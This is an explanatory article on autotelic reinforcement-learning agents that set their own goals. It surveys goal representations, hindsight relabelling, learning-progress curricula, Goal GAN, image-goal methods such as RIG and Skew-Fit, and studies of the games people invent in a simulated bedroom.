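# Autotelic agents: how artificial agents set their own goals, and why those goals are narrower than people's

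## What it means for an agent to set its own goals

An autotelic agent is a learning agent that generates its own goals, chooses which to pursue, and rewards itself for reaching them. The word joins the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end). Computing borrowed it from psychology, where Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used it for activities that people do for their own sake. Most autotelic agents so far have been robots, real or simulated, or characters in small virtual worlds. They push blocks or explore a maze without an assigned task, and their designers hope that they learn a broad range of skills by doing so. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) recently extended the term to teams of large language models (LLMs, neural networks trained on text) that plan, write and ship code with little human supervision.

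One reason to build agents that set their own goals is that designing every task by hand is impractical. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, pointed out that a robot capable of lifelong learning should eventually perform thousands of tasks. Someone would have to design a reward for each one, along with a series of easier versions to practise on. Children don't need this because they invent things to try, and an infant will often ignore the toy an adult picked out and go for the adult's keys. But an agent can only pursue goals it can represent. If all its goals are positions on a table, it cannot set itself the goal of finishing before the kettle boils, however well it learns.

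### Rewards, policies and goals

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. At each step the environment is in some *state*, such as the positions of a robot's gripper and a block on a table. The agent takes an *action*, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. The environment then enters a new state, and a reward function computes a number, the *reward*. The rule that picks an action for each state is the agent's *policy*, now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an attempt. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number no greater than 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward three steps away is multiplied by 0.729.

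In the classic set-up, an engineer writes one reward function and the resulting policy does one thing. A goal-conditioned policy takes the current goal as an input along with the state, so one network can push a block to x = 10 or x = 3, depending on the goal. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of learning about many goals from the same experience to Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993. Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced the single network in 2015. Its advantage is that practice on some goals helps with others, so a network that has learned to reach 9 and 11 has a fair chance of reaching 10 without having practised it.

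In their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020; journal version 2022), Colas, Karch and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R). Here z is a compact encoding that the policy uses to identify the current goal, and R is a goal-achievement function that takes the agent's behaviour and returns how far it met the goal. For the block, z is the number 10, and R might return 1 if the block lies within half a centimetre of that mark and 0 otherwise.

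A goal representation can fail in how it encodes the goal or in how it scores whether the goal has been achieved. A single number cannot express "gently". An English sentence can express both "gently" and "jump twice", but a goal-achievement function that looks at one state at a time cannot tell the second jump from the first. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning systems in their survey mostly score goals this way, unless a designer adds some record of the past to the state. So a richer encoding may not widen the range of goals an agent can pursue, because the agent may still be unable to score the goals it can now state.

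The general definition covers far more than block positions. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) allows a goal to be any function that scores a whole stretch of behaviour. One example is making a ball follow a target while keeping it away from walls and holes and using as little energy as possible. In the paper's experiments, though, the goals were target trajectories for an object's position, sound or light. A representation's goal space is the set of all goals it can express, and the goal spaces researchers have built are much smaller than their formalism permits.

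### One turn of the loop

Suppose the agent is the gripper, alone with its block. It first observes the state of the table. Then it generates possible goals, which in the simplest case are all the positions between the table's edges at 0 and 20 where the block could go. It selects one of them, 10, either at random or because it estimates that 10 is worth practising. It attempts the goal by running its policy with 10 as the goal input for a fixed number of steps, and stores every step in memory. The goal-achievement function then scores the result.

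Early in training that score is almost always zero, which gives the agent little information about how to improve. Relabelling lets it learn from these failures. When the block stops at x = 6 instead of the target, x = 10, the agent stores the attempt twice, once as a failure to reach 10 and once as a success at reaching 6. Both records contain the same movements, and the second is accurate because those movements did bring the block to 6. After a few hundred such attempts, the memory holds successes scattered over the table, and the network can begin to learn how the movement has to change with the target. The agent then updates its policy on these records, along with its way of selecting goals if that is also learned, and picks a new goal.

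The modern form of this relabelling trick comes from Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They compare it to a hockey player who misses the net to the right and can still learn that the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. In their cleanest demonstration, a toy problem, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent pays a penalty at every step until the string matches a target. At 40 bits there are more than a trillion strings, so an agent that learns only from hitting the target will in practice never learn anything. A standard algorithm solved the problem for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The same method trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects using only a signal of success or failure, and the policies then worked on a physical arm.

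Relabelling requires a way to identify a goal that the attempt did achieve. This is trivial when goals are positions, because the goal is where the block ended up. It is harder when goals are sentences, because someone or something has to supply a true description of the attempt. For a goal like "jump twice", that description has to cover the whole attempt, not just its last moment. A relabelled success can also be of limited use, for example when the gripper misses the block altogether and the attempt is relabelled as a success at leaving the block where it was.

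Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals. They list four things such an agent could learn: how to encode goals, which encodings are valid goals, how to select among them, and how to score them. They found only a few systems that learn all four. Their definition is broad enough to include a gripper that selects goals by drawing random numbers from a range an engineer fixed and scores itself with a rule the engineer wrote.

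### Choosing what to practise

Psychologists call a motivation intrinsic when a person does something for its own sake. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan use the example of a child doing homework to distinguish intrinsic from internal motivation. A child who works hard to get a dream job years later has an internal motive, but it is extrinsic because the homework serves a separate end. The motive is intrinsic if the child enjoys the maths problem as much as a video game. So a machine that computes its own reward is not necessarily intrinsically motivated.

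Oudeyer and Kaplan divide most computational versions of intrinsic motivation into two families. Knowledge-based motivation rewards an agent for novelty or surprise, measured by comparing its experience with what it knew or predicted. Competence-based motivation rewards an agent according to how well it reaches goals that it set for itself. Both produce something that looks like curiosity, but an agent that seeks surprise doesn't need goals, so only the competence-based family is autotelic in Colas and colleagues' sense.

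Surprise on its own is also a poor guide. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that seeks whatever it predicts worst and so keeps running into a wall, because the bounce is different every time. They instead rewarded a decrease in prediction error. But a robot's error also drops when it turns from a leaf in the wind to a blank wall, even though it has learned nothing. Their system therefore grouped similar situations into regions and measured progress within each region separately. When they ran it on a robot on a baby's play mat with some objects, the robot first spent its time on what was easy to learn, then moved to harder things, and avoided situations where there was nothing to learn.

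That robot measured progress in prediction. The same idea applied to goals is *learning progress*, the rate at which the agent's success on a goal is changing. A simple estimate is the absolute difference between the success rate over recent attempts and the rate over an earlier batch. If success at x = 10 has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, learning progress there is 0.3. Progress is 0 at x = 2, where success has held steady at 0.9, and at a spot beyond the gripper's reach, where success stays at 0. The agent therefore practises x = 10. The difference is absolute so that the agent also returns to goals it is getting worse at. If success at x = 2 later drops from 0.9 to 0.6 because training on other goals has disturbed the network, progress there becomes 0.3 and the agent practises it again.

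A cruder rule would be to practise whatever succeeds about half the time. This often works, but it fails when luck decides the outcome. An agent trying to make a coin land heads will succeed half the time however much it practises, and learning progress correctly values that goal at zero. However, learning progress takes many attempts to measure. With twenty attempts in each batch, the standard error on a rise in success rate from 0.2 to 0.5 is about 0.14, so a real gain of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from noise. This is tolerable for a few dozen goals but a serious obstacle when an agent writes its goals as sentences, and one later system has an LLM estimate learning progress instead.

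The step from prediction to goals took about a decade. When Oudeyer and Kaplan set out the competence-based family, they noted that hardly anyone had explored it. Forestier and colleagues turned it into a general method, the goal exploration process, and tried it in simulation, in Minecraft and on a humanoid robot. Their agents reused experience much as relabelling does. An agent that tried to push an object right but sent it left still learned something about pushing left. They also found that an agent free to explore many objects learned to control a particular one far more efficiently than an agent confined to that object from the start. Hindsight Experience Replay appeared in the same year and showed how deep networks could learn from scattered successes. Researchers could then combine the two approaches, and most systems now called autotelic build on that combination.

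### Whose goals they are

Many goal-conditioned agents never choose a goal. Matthews and colleagues train theirs in Craftax, a survival game, on a list of 512 conditions that range from standing next to a tree to crafting a diamond pickaxe. The training procedure draws a goal at random from the list and assigns it to the agent. Colas and colleagues call such agents externally motivated, but add that they can often be converted into autotelic agents simply by counting the goal-drawing mechanism as part of the agent. This is a fair point. An agent behaves the same whether or not a random draw from a fixed list counts as part of it, so the distinction can be slight.

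Whether an agent sets its own goals matters more when the choice depends on what the agent has learned, or when a person has a stake in it. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, observe that an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for our needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They borrow the idea of guided play from education research, in which the child chooses a goal and a tutor influences the choice. Guided play falls between direct instruction, in which the tutor sets every goal, and free play, in which the tutor sets none. Some agents discussed below only follow goals set by people or by a training system. They are included because the form of a goal limits what it can express, no matter who chose it.

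Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) criticize this form in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, a study of games that people made up in a simulated bedroom, published in a journal in 2025. They are sympathetic to the autotelic approach and think that agents would gain from richer goals. But they write that the goals in such systems often come from the positions of agents or objects, from short descriptions in natural language, or from "limited temporally-aware mechanisms", which are "all impoverished when compared with the diverse goals humans flexibly create".

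Colas and colleagues had already conceded much of this; they thought that the goal types in their survey were a small fraction of those that people pursue. Any disagreement is over why the agents' goals are so narrow, which could be because of the encodings, the goal-achievement functions, or only the modest goals that designers chose. The same questions apply to Davidson and colleagues' proposal to write goals as programs. The cases below test the criticism on five goals that people made or reported, checking whether each representation's encoding can express the goal and whether its goal-achievement function can score it.

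## The games people invented in a simulated bedroom

Calling an agent's goals impoverished requires a sample of human goals for comparison. Psychologists had few ways to collect one, because most experiments give participants a goal and study how they pursue it. Davidson and colleagues therefore put people in a simulated child's bedroom and asked them to make up a game. *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation* (Davidson, Gureckis and Lake, 2022) reported the first results, and the full analysis followed in 2025.

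The room ran in a web browser and contained furniture, balls, blocks and other household objects. Participants could walk around, crouch, pick things up, turn them, put them down or throw them. They could also open drawers and switch lights on and off. The room came in three versions with different amounts of toys, and each participant was randomly assigned to one. Participants explored until they had an idea for a game, then typed in any setup it needed, how to play it and how to score it. They played it at least once and could then revise it. The game had to be for one player, use only the room and its contents, and include a scoring system. Participants took 44 minutes on average and earned $10, plus $2 if their game met those conditions.

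Davidson and colleagues contacted 192 people through Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies. Of these, 114 finished the experiment, and another 12 had technical difficulties but still received payment. The researchers excluded eight games that broke the rules, six duplicates, and six games that were unclear or underspecified. They also excluded two games as too complex to model. One referred to the software's controls, and the other combined several games in one description. That left 98 games, although subtracting the 22 exclusions from 114 gives 92. A likely explanation is that the six duplicates were extra submissions from people already counted, since some came from participants who had restarted the experiment.

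### Shared parts and one-off inventions

The games varied more in their details than in their themes. In 75 of the 98, players scored only by throwing things. Most of the others involved building something or putting objects in their proper places, and five mixed these elements. In one game, the player had to drop blocks one at a time, each next to the last, to make a path from the rug to the desk. Within the throwing games, people varied what the player threw, where it had to land, where the player had to stand, and whether the object had to bounce off a wall or a ramp on the way. Only two of the 98 games were identical.

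People also relied on physical common sense. The software treated all handheld objects alike, so a player could throw a block as easily as a ball. Yet most participants' games involved throwing balls and stacking blocks. A few involved throwing blocks, but none involved stacking balls. One participant who chose a large beach ball specified that it should land *on* the bin, because it wouldn't fit inside. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a rich language for describing goals is not enough on its own. A system that used one to combine objects and actions at random could propose a tower of balls as easily as a tower of blocks.

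Participants also used whatever toys they found. Only 23% of the games from the medium version of the room were playable in the sparsest version, because the rest needed objects that it lacked. Participants could have invented games that worked in all three versions, since the furniture and walls were the same in each. A game can also do without objects altogether, as in the researchers' example of walking in circles around the room for a point per lap.

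To count what the games had in common, the researchers translated each one by hand into a short program, in a language they designed for the purpose. They then broke the programs into *structures*. A structure is a condition together with how long it must hold, with the particular objects blanked out. "The player holds a ball at some moment" and "the player holds a block at some moment" are therefore the same structure. A plain game of throwing a ball into a bin needs three:

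1. At some moment, the player holds the ball.
2. For a stretch of time after that, the ball is moving and the player isn't holding it.
3. At some moment after that, the ball is still and in the bin.

Davidson and colleagues found 126 distinct structures. The most common, the condition for an object in flight, occurred 62 times. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while 63 structures, exactly half, appeared only once.

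The heavy use of five structures is evidence that people build games from shared parts. The participants worked separately, yet they kept using and varying the same few conditions. Requiring the player to stand next to the desk, for example, turns an old throwing game into a new one. The 63 one-off structures are evidence of invention, because people choosing from a short list would have repeated one another's choices. Those 63 account for about 12% of occurrences. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, this means that about one in eight of the structures in the next few games collected the same way would have been new.

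A structure that appears only once needn't be strange, though. One participant's game was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Its program contains two structures that no other game used, but they only combine ordinary conditions in a new way: the player is on the rug, the block is moving, and nothing is broken. The exact counts depend on how the researchers wrote the programs. In their 2022 analysis, Davidson and colleagues counted 133 structures. Four of these accounted for 47.9% of occurrences, and 57% appeared only once. The pattern is much the same in both counts, so it is unlikely to be an accident of how the games were translated into programs in one of them.

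Translating by hand could still have changed what people meant. To check, Davidson and colleagues ran the programs on recordings of the participants playing. Of the 98 participants, 86 had satisfied at least one part of their own game as translated, and 56 had satisfied every part. This is moderately reassuring. Nobody paid the participants to play well, so some of the other 42 may have failed at a game that was translated accurately. But a participant can also satisfy every part of a program that leaves out something they cared about.

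### What the bedroom leaves out

The room was meant to evoke children's play, but the participants were adults recruited online. They all played in versions of one room, and throwing may have been so popular because that room had balls, a bin and a control for throwing. Each person contributed only one game, so the data can't show whether people reuse parts of their own earlier inventions. The games also had to be solitary, and people invented and played them in one sitting, so the collection includes no group games like tag and no games that take a month.

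The scoring rule is a subtler restriction. Davidson and colleagues argue that it excludes little, since any goal can be scored by giving the player a point for achieving it. That is true once someone has decided what counts as achieving the goal, but for many human goals that decision is the hard part. The researchers also designed their program language by studying the games people submitted, and excluded games that were too vague or too complicated to translate. This was sensible for an analysis of structure, but it means that the language's ability to express all 98 remaining games is weak evidence that programs can express human goals in general. The dataset is much better evidence against simpler representations, because a representation that can't express these games fails on unusually clear goals.

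A second dataset removes some of these limits. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, collected 394 goals in a two-dimensional game modelled on *Angry Birds*, in which the player launches a ball at a chosen power and angle. Each participant saw five layouts and invented a goal for each, so one person's goals can be compared with one another. Many goals included extras. One participant offered ten points for landing the ball in a basket and two for each box broken on the way. But the participants were again recruited online and were told to invent goals that were objectively measurable and reasonably achievable.

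### Goals with no practical use

People often pursue goals that serve no evident purpose, not even gathering information. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) proposes that this habit helps people think. That is a reason to judge artificial agents partly by whether they can invent whimsical games, though an engineer who wants a robot to load a dishwasher may not care whether it can also invent a game with a beach ball.

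Chu and colleagues argue that a goal carries information, even if it is foolish or unachievable. It determines what would count as a solution, so a person can use it to sort through ideas and plans, including ideas that nothing in their past experience suggests. Even after the goal is abandoned, other people can use the plans for their own purposes and adapt them over generations, which Chu and colleagues regard as one of the drivers of cultural evolution.

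One of their examples is Gareth Wild, a company director from south-east London who decided in 2015 to park in every space at his local supermarket. He did it during his weekly shop, and it took six years. According to the BBC's *Car parking*, he used satellite pictures to divide the car park into six zones, counted 211 spaces after leaving out disabled and motorcycle bays, and recorded each one he used in a spreadsheet. He compared it to collecting football stickers, "but a really boring version of it". His case illustrates the argument well because the goal was useless but gave him a problem with a definite structure, and he devised a map, a classification and a record-keeping system to solve it. Williams's *Dad completes challenge to park in every space at local parking lot* (2026) reports that he later moved to another town and used the same method on a car park with 108 spaces, which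 took him about 19 months.

Experiments support the claim that people go to needless effort. *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* (Chu, 2023) found that young children chose needlessly effortful actions when playing, although they kept their effort low when pursuing similar goals outside play. Children and adults also stuck with a goal they had chosen when an easier one was available. In *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023), four- and five-year-olds who saw someone act inefficiently inferred that the person was playing.

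The evidence that such goals improve thinking is less direct. The entry on play in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science offers the idea only as a "speculative possibility". There are other explanations for why people hold on to their goals. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that persistence saves mental effort, protects a task from interference, and keeps people motivated when any reward is far off. Persisting with a sensible goal would bring the same benefits, so they explain why people stick to goals better than why people choose foolish ones. To test Chu and colleagues' idea directly, researchers could give some people an odd goal and others none, then compare the ideas they came up with.

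If Chu and colleagues are right, the usual ways of choosing goals for agents would miss some goals that people pursue. An agent that selects goals by learning progress, for example, would have no reason to take up Wild's project. He could already park, so his success rate at any given space wasn't going to improve, and a single attempt at the whole project took six years. Whether an agent could represent this goal at all is a separate question from whether it would choose it.

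### Five test goals

Three of the five test goals come from the bedroom. The other two come from elsewhere because the experiment ruled out goals that last for years or that nobody can state precisely.

| Goal | Where it comes from | What it mainly demands |
|---|---|---|
| Throw balls into a bin for points | Bedroom experiment | Object categories and counting |
| Build the tallest tower of blocks | Bedroom experiment | Maximising |
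| Throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything | Bedroom experiment | Conditions held over time |
| Park once in every space of a supermarket car park | Gareth Wild | Memory of past episodes |
| Do well in school | An example from Davidson and colleagues | Coping with vagueness |

Several participants invented some version of the bin game. One awarded a point for each dodgeball in the bin and subtracted a point for every five throws. Any dodgeball counts, so the encoding has to refer to a category of objects. Coordinates for one particular ball would describe only a single throw. The goal-achievement function also has to count successes, which it can't do from the final state alone. A player who scores ten times with the same ball leaves only one ball in the bin. Davidson and colleagues also point out that, in any single state, a ball lying still in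 the bin looks the same whether the player threw it or placed it there.

The participant who proposed the tower goal wanted as many pieces in the tower as possible and gave a point for each level. A function that returns only success or failure doesn't suit this goal, because no fixed height counts as success. Seven blocks is a good result if nobody can manage eight, but a poor one if ten is easy. The agent needs a score that keeps rising with the tower. That score is the easiest of the five to calculate, because the agent can count the levels of a standing tower in a single look. It becomes harder if the wording changes slightly, so that the goal is to stack as many blocks as possible before the tower falls. The blocks then end up in a heap on the floor, and the agent has to remember how high the tower got.

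A throw from the rug can't be judged by its start and end states alone. The player could step off the rug while the block is in the air and step back on before it lands, leaving the same final state as a fair throw, so the goal-achievement function has to check the player's position throughout. A broken lamp stays broken, but the final state doesn't show which throw broke it. In Davidson and colleagues' program, no lamp or computer may be broken while the block is flying, so a lamp that broke on the first throw would invalidate every later one until the player reset the room. The participant may or may not have intended this.

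Wild's goal requires an even longer memory. In reinforcement learning, an *episode* is a separate attempt, after which the environment usually starts afresh. Each of Wild's shopping trips was an episode. Even a complete recording of the trip on which he parked in space F20 wouldn't show that this was the last space he needed. An agent with this goal needs a record that carries over from one episode to the next, like Wild's spreadsheet. Its policy also needs access to that record, because parking in the same space again makes no progress toward the goal.

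Davidson and colleagues give doing well in school as an example of a goal that has no obvious translation into a program. No participant proposed it, and the researchers would probably have excluded it as too vague. A program could easily score any single reading of the goal, for example by returning a pupil's average grade, but that program would give a top score to a pupil who had taken only the easiest courses. The researchers suggest that an agent might instead represent such a goal as a probability distribution over many programs, each capturing one reading of it.

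## Goals as positions to reach: Goal GAN

Davidson and colleagues criticise goals that come from the positions of agents or objects, and Goal GAN is one of the systems they cite. Florensa, Held and colleagues built it to teach a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk to any point in a maze (*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2017). The ant controls eight joints, and its state is described by 41 numbers, including its joint angles and velocities. Each goal is only two numbers, the x and y coordinates that the centre of its body should reach.

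The ant will almost never land on an exact point, so each goal g covers a small region around its target:

S^g = { s : d(f(s), g) ≤ ε }

Here f picks out the part of the state s that the goal concerns, which is the body's coordinates for the ant. The function d measures distance, and ε is the tolerance, half a metre for the ant. The reward is 1 if the ant's new state lies in the region and 0 otherwise. With a goal of (3, 2), an ant at (3.3, 2.3) is 0.42 metres away and succeeds, while an ant at (3.4, 2.4) is 0.57 metres away and doesn't. An attempt ends when the ant enters the region or after 500 steps. The total reward is therefore 1 or 0, and its average over many attempts is the probability of success.

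The ant observes the angle of every joint, but it can't set itself the goal of standing on three legs because f keeps only the coordinates. The designers imposed this restriction. Florensa and colleagues point out that their method would work with any rule that returns 0 or 1 for a state, even one that doesn't use a distance.

### Goals of intermediate difficulty

An untrained ant that draws goals at random from the whole maze will fail at nearly all of them and learn very little. It also learns little if it only repeats goals it has mastered. Florensa and colleagues therefore have it practise *goals of intermediate difficulty*, whose probability of success under the current policy lies between two chosen bounds, 0.1 and 0.9.

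Suppose the maze is U-shaped and the ant starts at one end. It reaches a goal at the far end with probability 0.02, a goal at the bend with probability 0.4, and a goal beside the start with probability 0.95. Only the goal at the bend falls within the bounds. The ant would reach the far goal only about once in fifty attempts, and it has almost no room to improve on the goal beside the start.

However, the ant has to estimate these probabilities, and for most goals it has at most four attempts to use. Four attempts can only give an estimate of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so in practice the rule keeps any goal that the ant both reached and missed at least once. The goal at the bend would pass this test about 84% of the time, the goal beside the start about 19%, and the far one about 8%. The labels are therefore noisy but mostly correct. With so few attempts, the exact bounds hardly matter, because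 any lower bound between 0 and 0.25 gives the same labels, as does any upper bound between 0.75 and 1. The version of Goal GAN in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the counting with a neural network that predicts success.

Florensa and colleagues assume that if the ant can reach a goal at all, some policy reaches it reliably. This assumption is reasonable in a maze, and it excludes goals that depend on luck, such as making a coin land heads. They also tried selecting goals by learning progress, and the ant learned about equally well, although this took more attempts. Where luck plays little part, intermediate difficulty can therefore replace learning progress and requires fewer attempts. Some later systems that use LLMs have their own difficulty rules.

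### How the generator learns

The rule can only sort goals that the ant has already tried. To produce new ones, Florensa and colleagues use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks with opposing objectives, best known for producing realistic images. The *generator* turns a few random numbers into a goal, and the *discriminator* gives each goal a score. Training proceeds in rounds:

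1. Before the first round, the untrained ant moves around, and the generator learns to produce positions like those it visited. Without this step, nearly all the first goals would be out of reach.
2. The generator produces 200 goals. The system adds 100 from earlier rounds, so that the ant doesn't forget how to reach them.
3. The ant practises these goals, and reinforcement learning updates its policy.
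4. The system gives each goal a label y, which is 1 if its success rate fell within the bounds and 0 if it didn't.
5. The two networks train on the labelled goals, and the next round begins at step 2.

In step 5 the discriminator D adjusts its scores to minimise

E_g[ y(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)² ] + E_z[ (D(G(z)) + 1)² ]

where E is an average, z is the random input and G(z) is the goal that the generator makes from it. The formula pulls the score towards 1 for goals of intermediate difficulty. It pulls the score towards −1 for goals that were too easy or too hard, and for whatever the generator has just produced. Suppose that the discriminator currently scores all three goals in the U-shaped maze at 0.2. The goal at the bend contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 to the loss, and each of the other two contributes (0.2 + 1)² = 1.44. Training then raises the first score and lowers the others.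 A standard GAN has no term for rejected examples. Florensa and colleagues added one because suitable goals are scarce, and the unsuitable ones also carry information about where to look.

The generator minimises E_z[ D(G(z))² ], so it learns to produce goals that the discriminator scores 0. The generator aims for 0, even though suitable goals have a target of 1, because the discriminator is also trained to score every generated goal −1. Once the generated goals have the same distribution as the suitable ones, each goal appears equally often with a target of 1 and a target of −1, and a score of 0 gives the smallest error.

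The system also adds random noise to each generated goal, so some land slightly beyond the area the ant can reach. As the policy improves, goals near the start become too easy and are no longer used, while goals further along become feasible. In the open arena, the generated goals formed a ring around the starting point that grew during training.

### Results in the mazes

Florensa and colleagues tested the ant in an open square ten metres across and in a U-shaped maze. They measured *coverage*, the average probability of success over all the goals the ant could feasibly reach. They compared Goal GAN with choosing goals uniformly at random and with two earlier methods. SAGG-RIAC divides the goal space into regions and chooses among them by progress, while asymmetric self-play has one policy set goals for another. Goal GAN learned faster than all three in both settings, averaged over ten runs.

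Distance to the goal can be a bad reward even when it is a good test of success. Another baseline drew random goals and penalised the ant at every step in proportion to its distance from the target. The ant learned to stand still to avoid larger penalties.

Only about 20% of the goals in each round, including the 100 old ones, were of intermediate difficulty, but the ant still learned almost as fast as one trained only on such goals. Florensa and colleagues found the comparison ant's goals by drawing goals at random and testing each one, which took orders of magnitude more attempts. When they trained the generator on every goal from the previous round, regardless of difficulty label, the ant learned more slowly. The improvement therefore came partly from selecting goals by difficulty and not just from gradually widening the set of goals.

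In a maze with several corridors, the researchers replaced the ant with a moving point. Coverage rose from 1.4% in the first round to 53% in the tenth, 78% in the thirtieth and 98% in the hundredth. The generator placed goals in several corridors at once, although no one had specified how many there were. In the last experiment, the point moved in up to six dimensions but could reach less than a thousandth of the space. As dimensions were added, coverage stayed far higher with Goal GAN than with random goals. The distance penalty solved this task perfectly, though, because the best policy was to travel in a straight line.

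### Why positions were convenient

When goals are positions, a designer can define the goal-achievement function with little work, by measuring a distance and comparing it with a tolerance. Relabelling is just as easy, and it can use any position the agent passed through, not only the last one. *GCHR* (2025) writes the goals available for relabelling the step at time t as { φ(s_t′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T }, where φ has the same role as f above and T is the end of the attempt. If the ant wanders for 500 steps without reaching its target, its movement at step 100 can still count as progress towards any of about 400 later positions. Goal GAN didn't use relabelling, although Florensa and colleagues suggested combining the two.

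Someone still has to supply the coordinates, which is easy in a simulator. A physical robot needs sensors or software to locate each object, and an engineer has to decide which objects matter. A robot with a camera could avoid the need for coordinates by using an image as its goal and trying to make the scene match it.

### Images as goals

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) built such a system, called RIG, in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*. They couldn't measure how close a puck was to its goal by comparing images pixel by pixel, because a puck that slides slightly more than its own width changes as many pixels as one that crosses the whole table.

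RIG instead uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from it. The reward is −‖e(s) − e(g)‖, where e(s) and e(g) are the lists for the current image and the goal image, so it rises as the lists get closer. RIG generates a goal by drawing a random list from the distribution of compressed images.

It also uses these random lists for relabelling. Half of the relabelled goals come from later in the same attempt, as in hindsight experience replay, and half come from the autoencoder. The second half would be nearly useless with a reward of 0 or 1, since the robot almost never reached those goals. With a distance as the reward, the robot can learn whether a movement brought it closer to a goal, even if it missed that goal by a long way.

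On a physical robot arm, RIG pushed a puck to within 4.5 centimetres of its target on average over 15 trials. Hindsight experience replay with pixel distance left the puck 14.9 centimetres away. Unlike a fixed list of coordinates, an image can also represent a changing number of objects. In simulation, a policy trained with two pucks worked equally well in tests with none, one or two.

RIG tends to generate goal images like those it has mostly seen, so a robot that has rarely opened a door will mostly get goals in which the door is closed. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) corrected this by giving rare images more weight when training the model that proposes goals. An image s gets the weight q(s)^α, where q(s) is the model's estimate of how common the image is and α is a negative number, typically −1. Suppose the door is closed in 95 of 100 images and open in 5, and each group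 counts as one kind of image. With α = −1, each closed-door image gets a weight of 1/0.95 and each open-door image gets 1/0.05. Both groups then have a total weight of 100, so half of the new goals show an open door.

Pong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this process converges to a uniform spread of goals over all valid states. Their physical robot learned to open a door with a 95% success rate, using only camera images and no human-written reward. It opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost always after five and a half. RIG without the weighting began to open it only after five hours. They also compared Skew-Fit with Goal GAN's generator on an ant in a labyrinth. Goal GAN mostly set goals near the start, and only Skew-Fit made significant progress. Because they ran the generator inside their own training set-up, the comparison tests its choice of goals,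 not the whole original system.

### Features the agent cannot control

An image goal specifies everything in the picture. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the colour of the sky. An agent whose goal is an image of the garden under a blue sky can walk to the garden on a grey day and still not reach its goal. It might spend its time trying to change the sky. Favouring rare images could make this worse, because an unusual cloud can make an image as rare as an open door can.

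A goal can also be impossible because of where the agent starts. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) criticises RIG for assuming that the robot can reach every scene in its data at any time. A robot that saw a red cup on Monday may imagine moving it on Tuesday, when there is only a blue cup on the table. The paper proposes imagining goals that fit the current scene. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) describes this as only a partial solution, because the model still has no explicit knowledge of physics.

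Coordinates avoid the sky problem only because an engineer has already left the sky out. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) proposes a way for the agent to learn what to leave out. It describes a goal by the number of steps needed to reach it from every other state. The walk to the garden takes the same number of steps under any sky, so in principle the description doesn't include the sky. In practice, an agent can't measure the distance from every state, so it uses a limited set of landmarks. The method improved goal-reaching across 20 simulated tasks in which agents learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour.

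How much an agent gains may also depend on how its policy uses the description. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues didn't vary how the policy combines the goal with the current state. Even in principle, step counts can filter out only things that the agent can't affect, so irrelevant things that it can affect remain. If the goal is to have a block on the desk and the robot can also move the lamp, the lamp's position changes the number of steps and so remains part of the goal.

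### Goal-reaching agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent agents are much better at reaching positions. Several use *contrastive reinforcement learning*, which learns a measure of closeness from experience. One network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a goal. Training moves the two lists closer together if the agent later visited that goal in the same attempt, and further apart if the goal comes from a different attempt. The policy then learns to choose actions whose lists are close to the goal's. Every visited state serves as a goal, as in relabelling, but training doesn't need a hand-written reward function.

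Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, applied this method with far deeper networks than the field's usual two to five layers. In a simulated humanoid task, going from 4 layers to 64 raised the time spent near the goal from about 13 steps in 1,000 to 649. In one maze, the 4-layer network seemed to measure closeness by straight-line distance, even through a wall, while the 64-layer network had learned the maze's layout. With 256 layers, a humanoid learned to vault over a wall. The largest networks had 1,024 layers and took 134 hours to train, compared with about three hours for 4 layers. The gains mostly disappeared when agents learned from fixed recordings instead of exploring for themselves.

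The training procedure chooses these agents' goals, drawing each one at random from a distribution that the designers fixed in advance. A goal may be just a few of the numbers in the state. One could count the random draw as part of the agent, as with the agents in Craftax, but nothing the agent learns affects which goal comes next.

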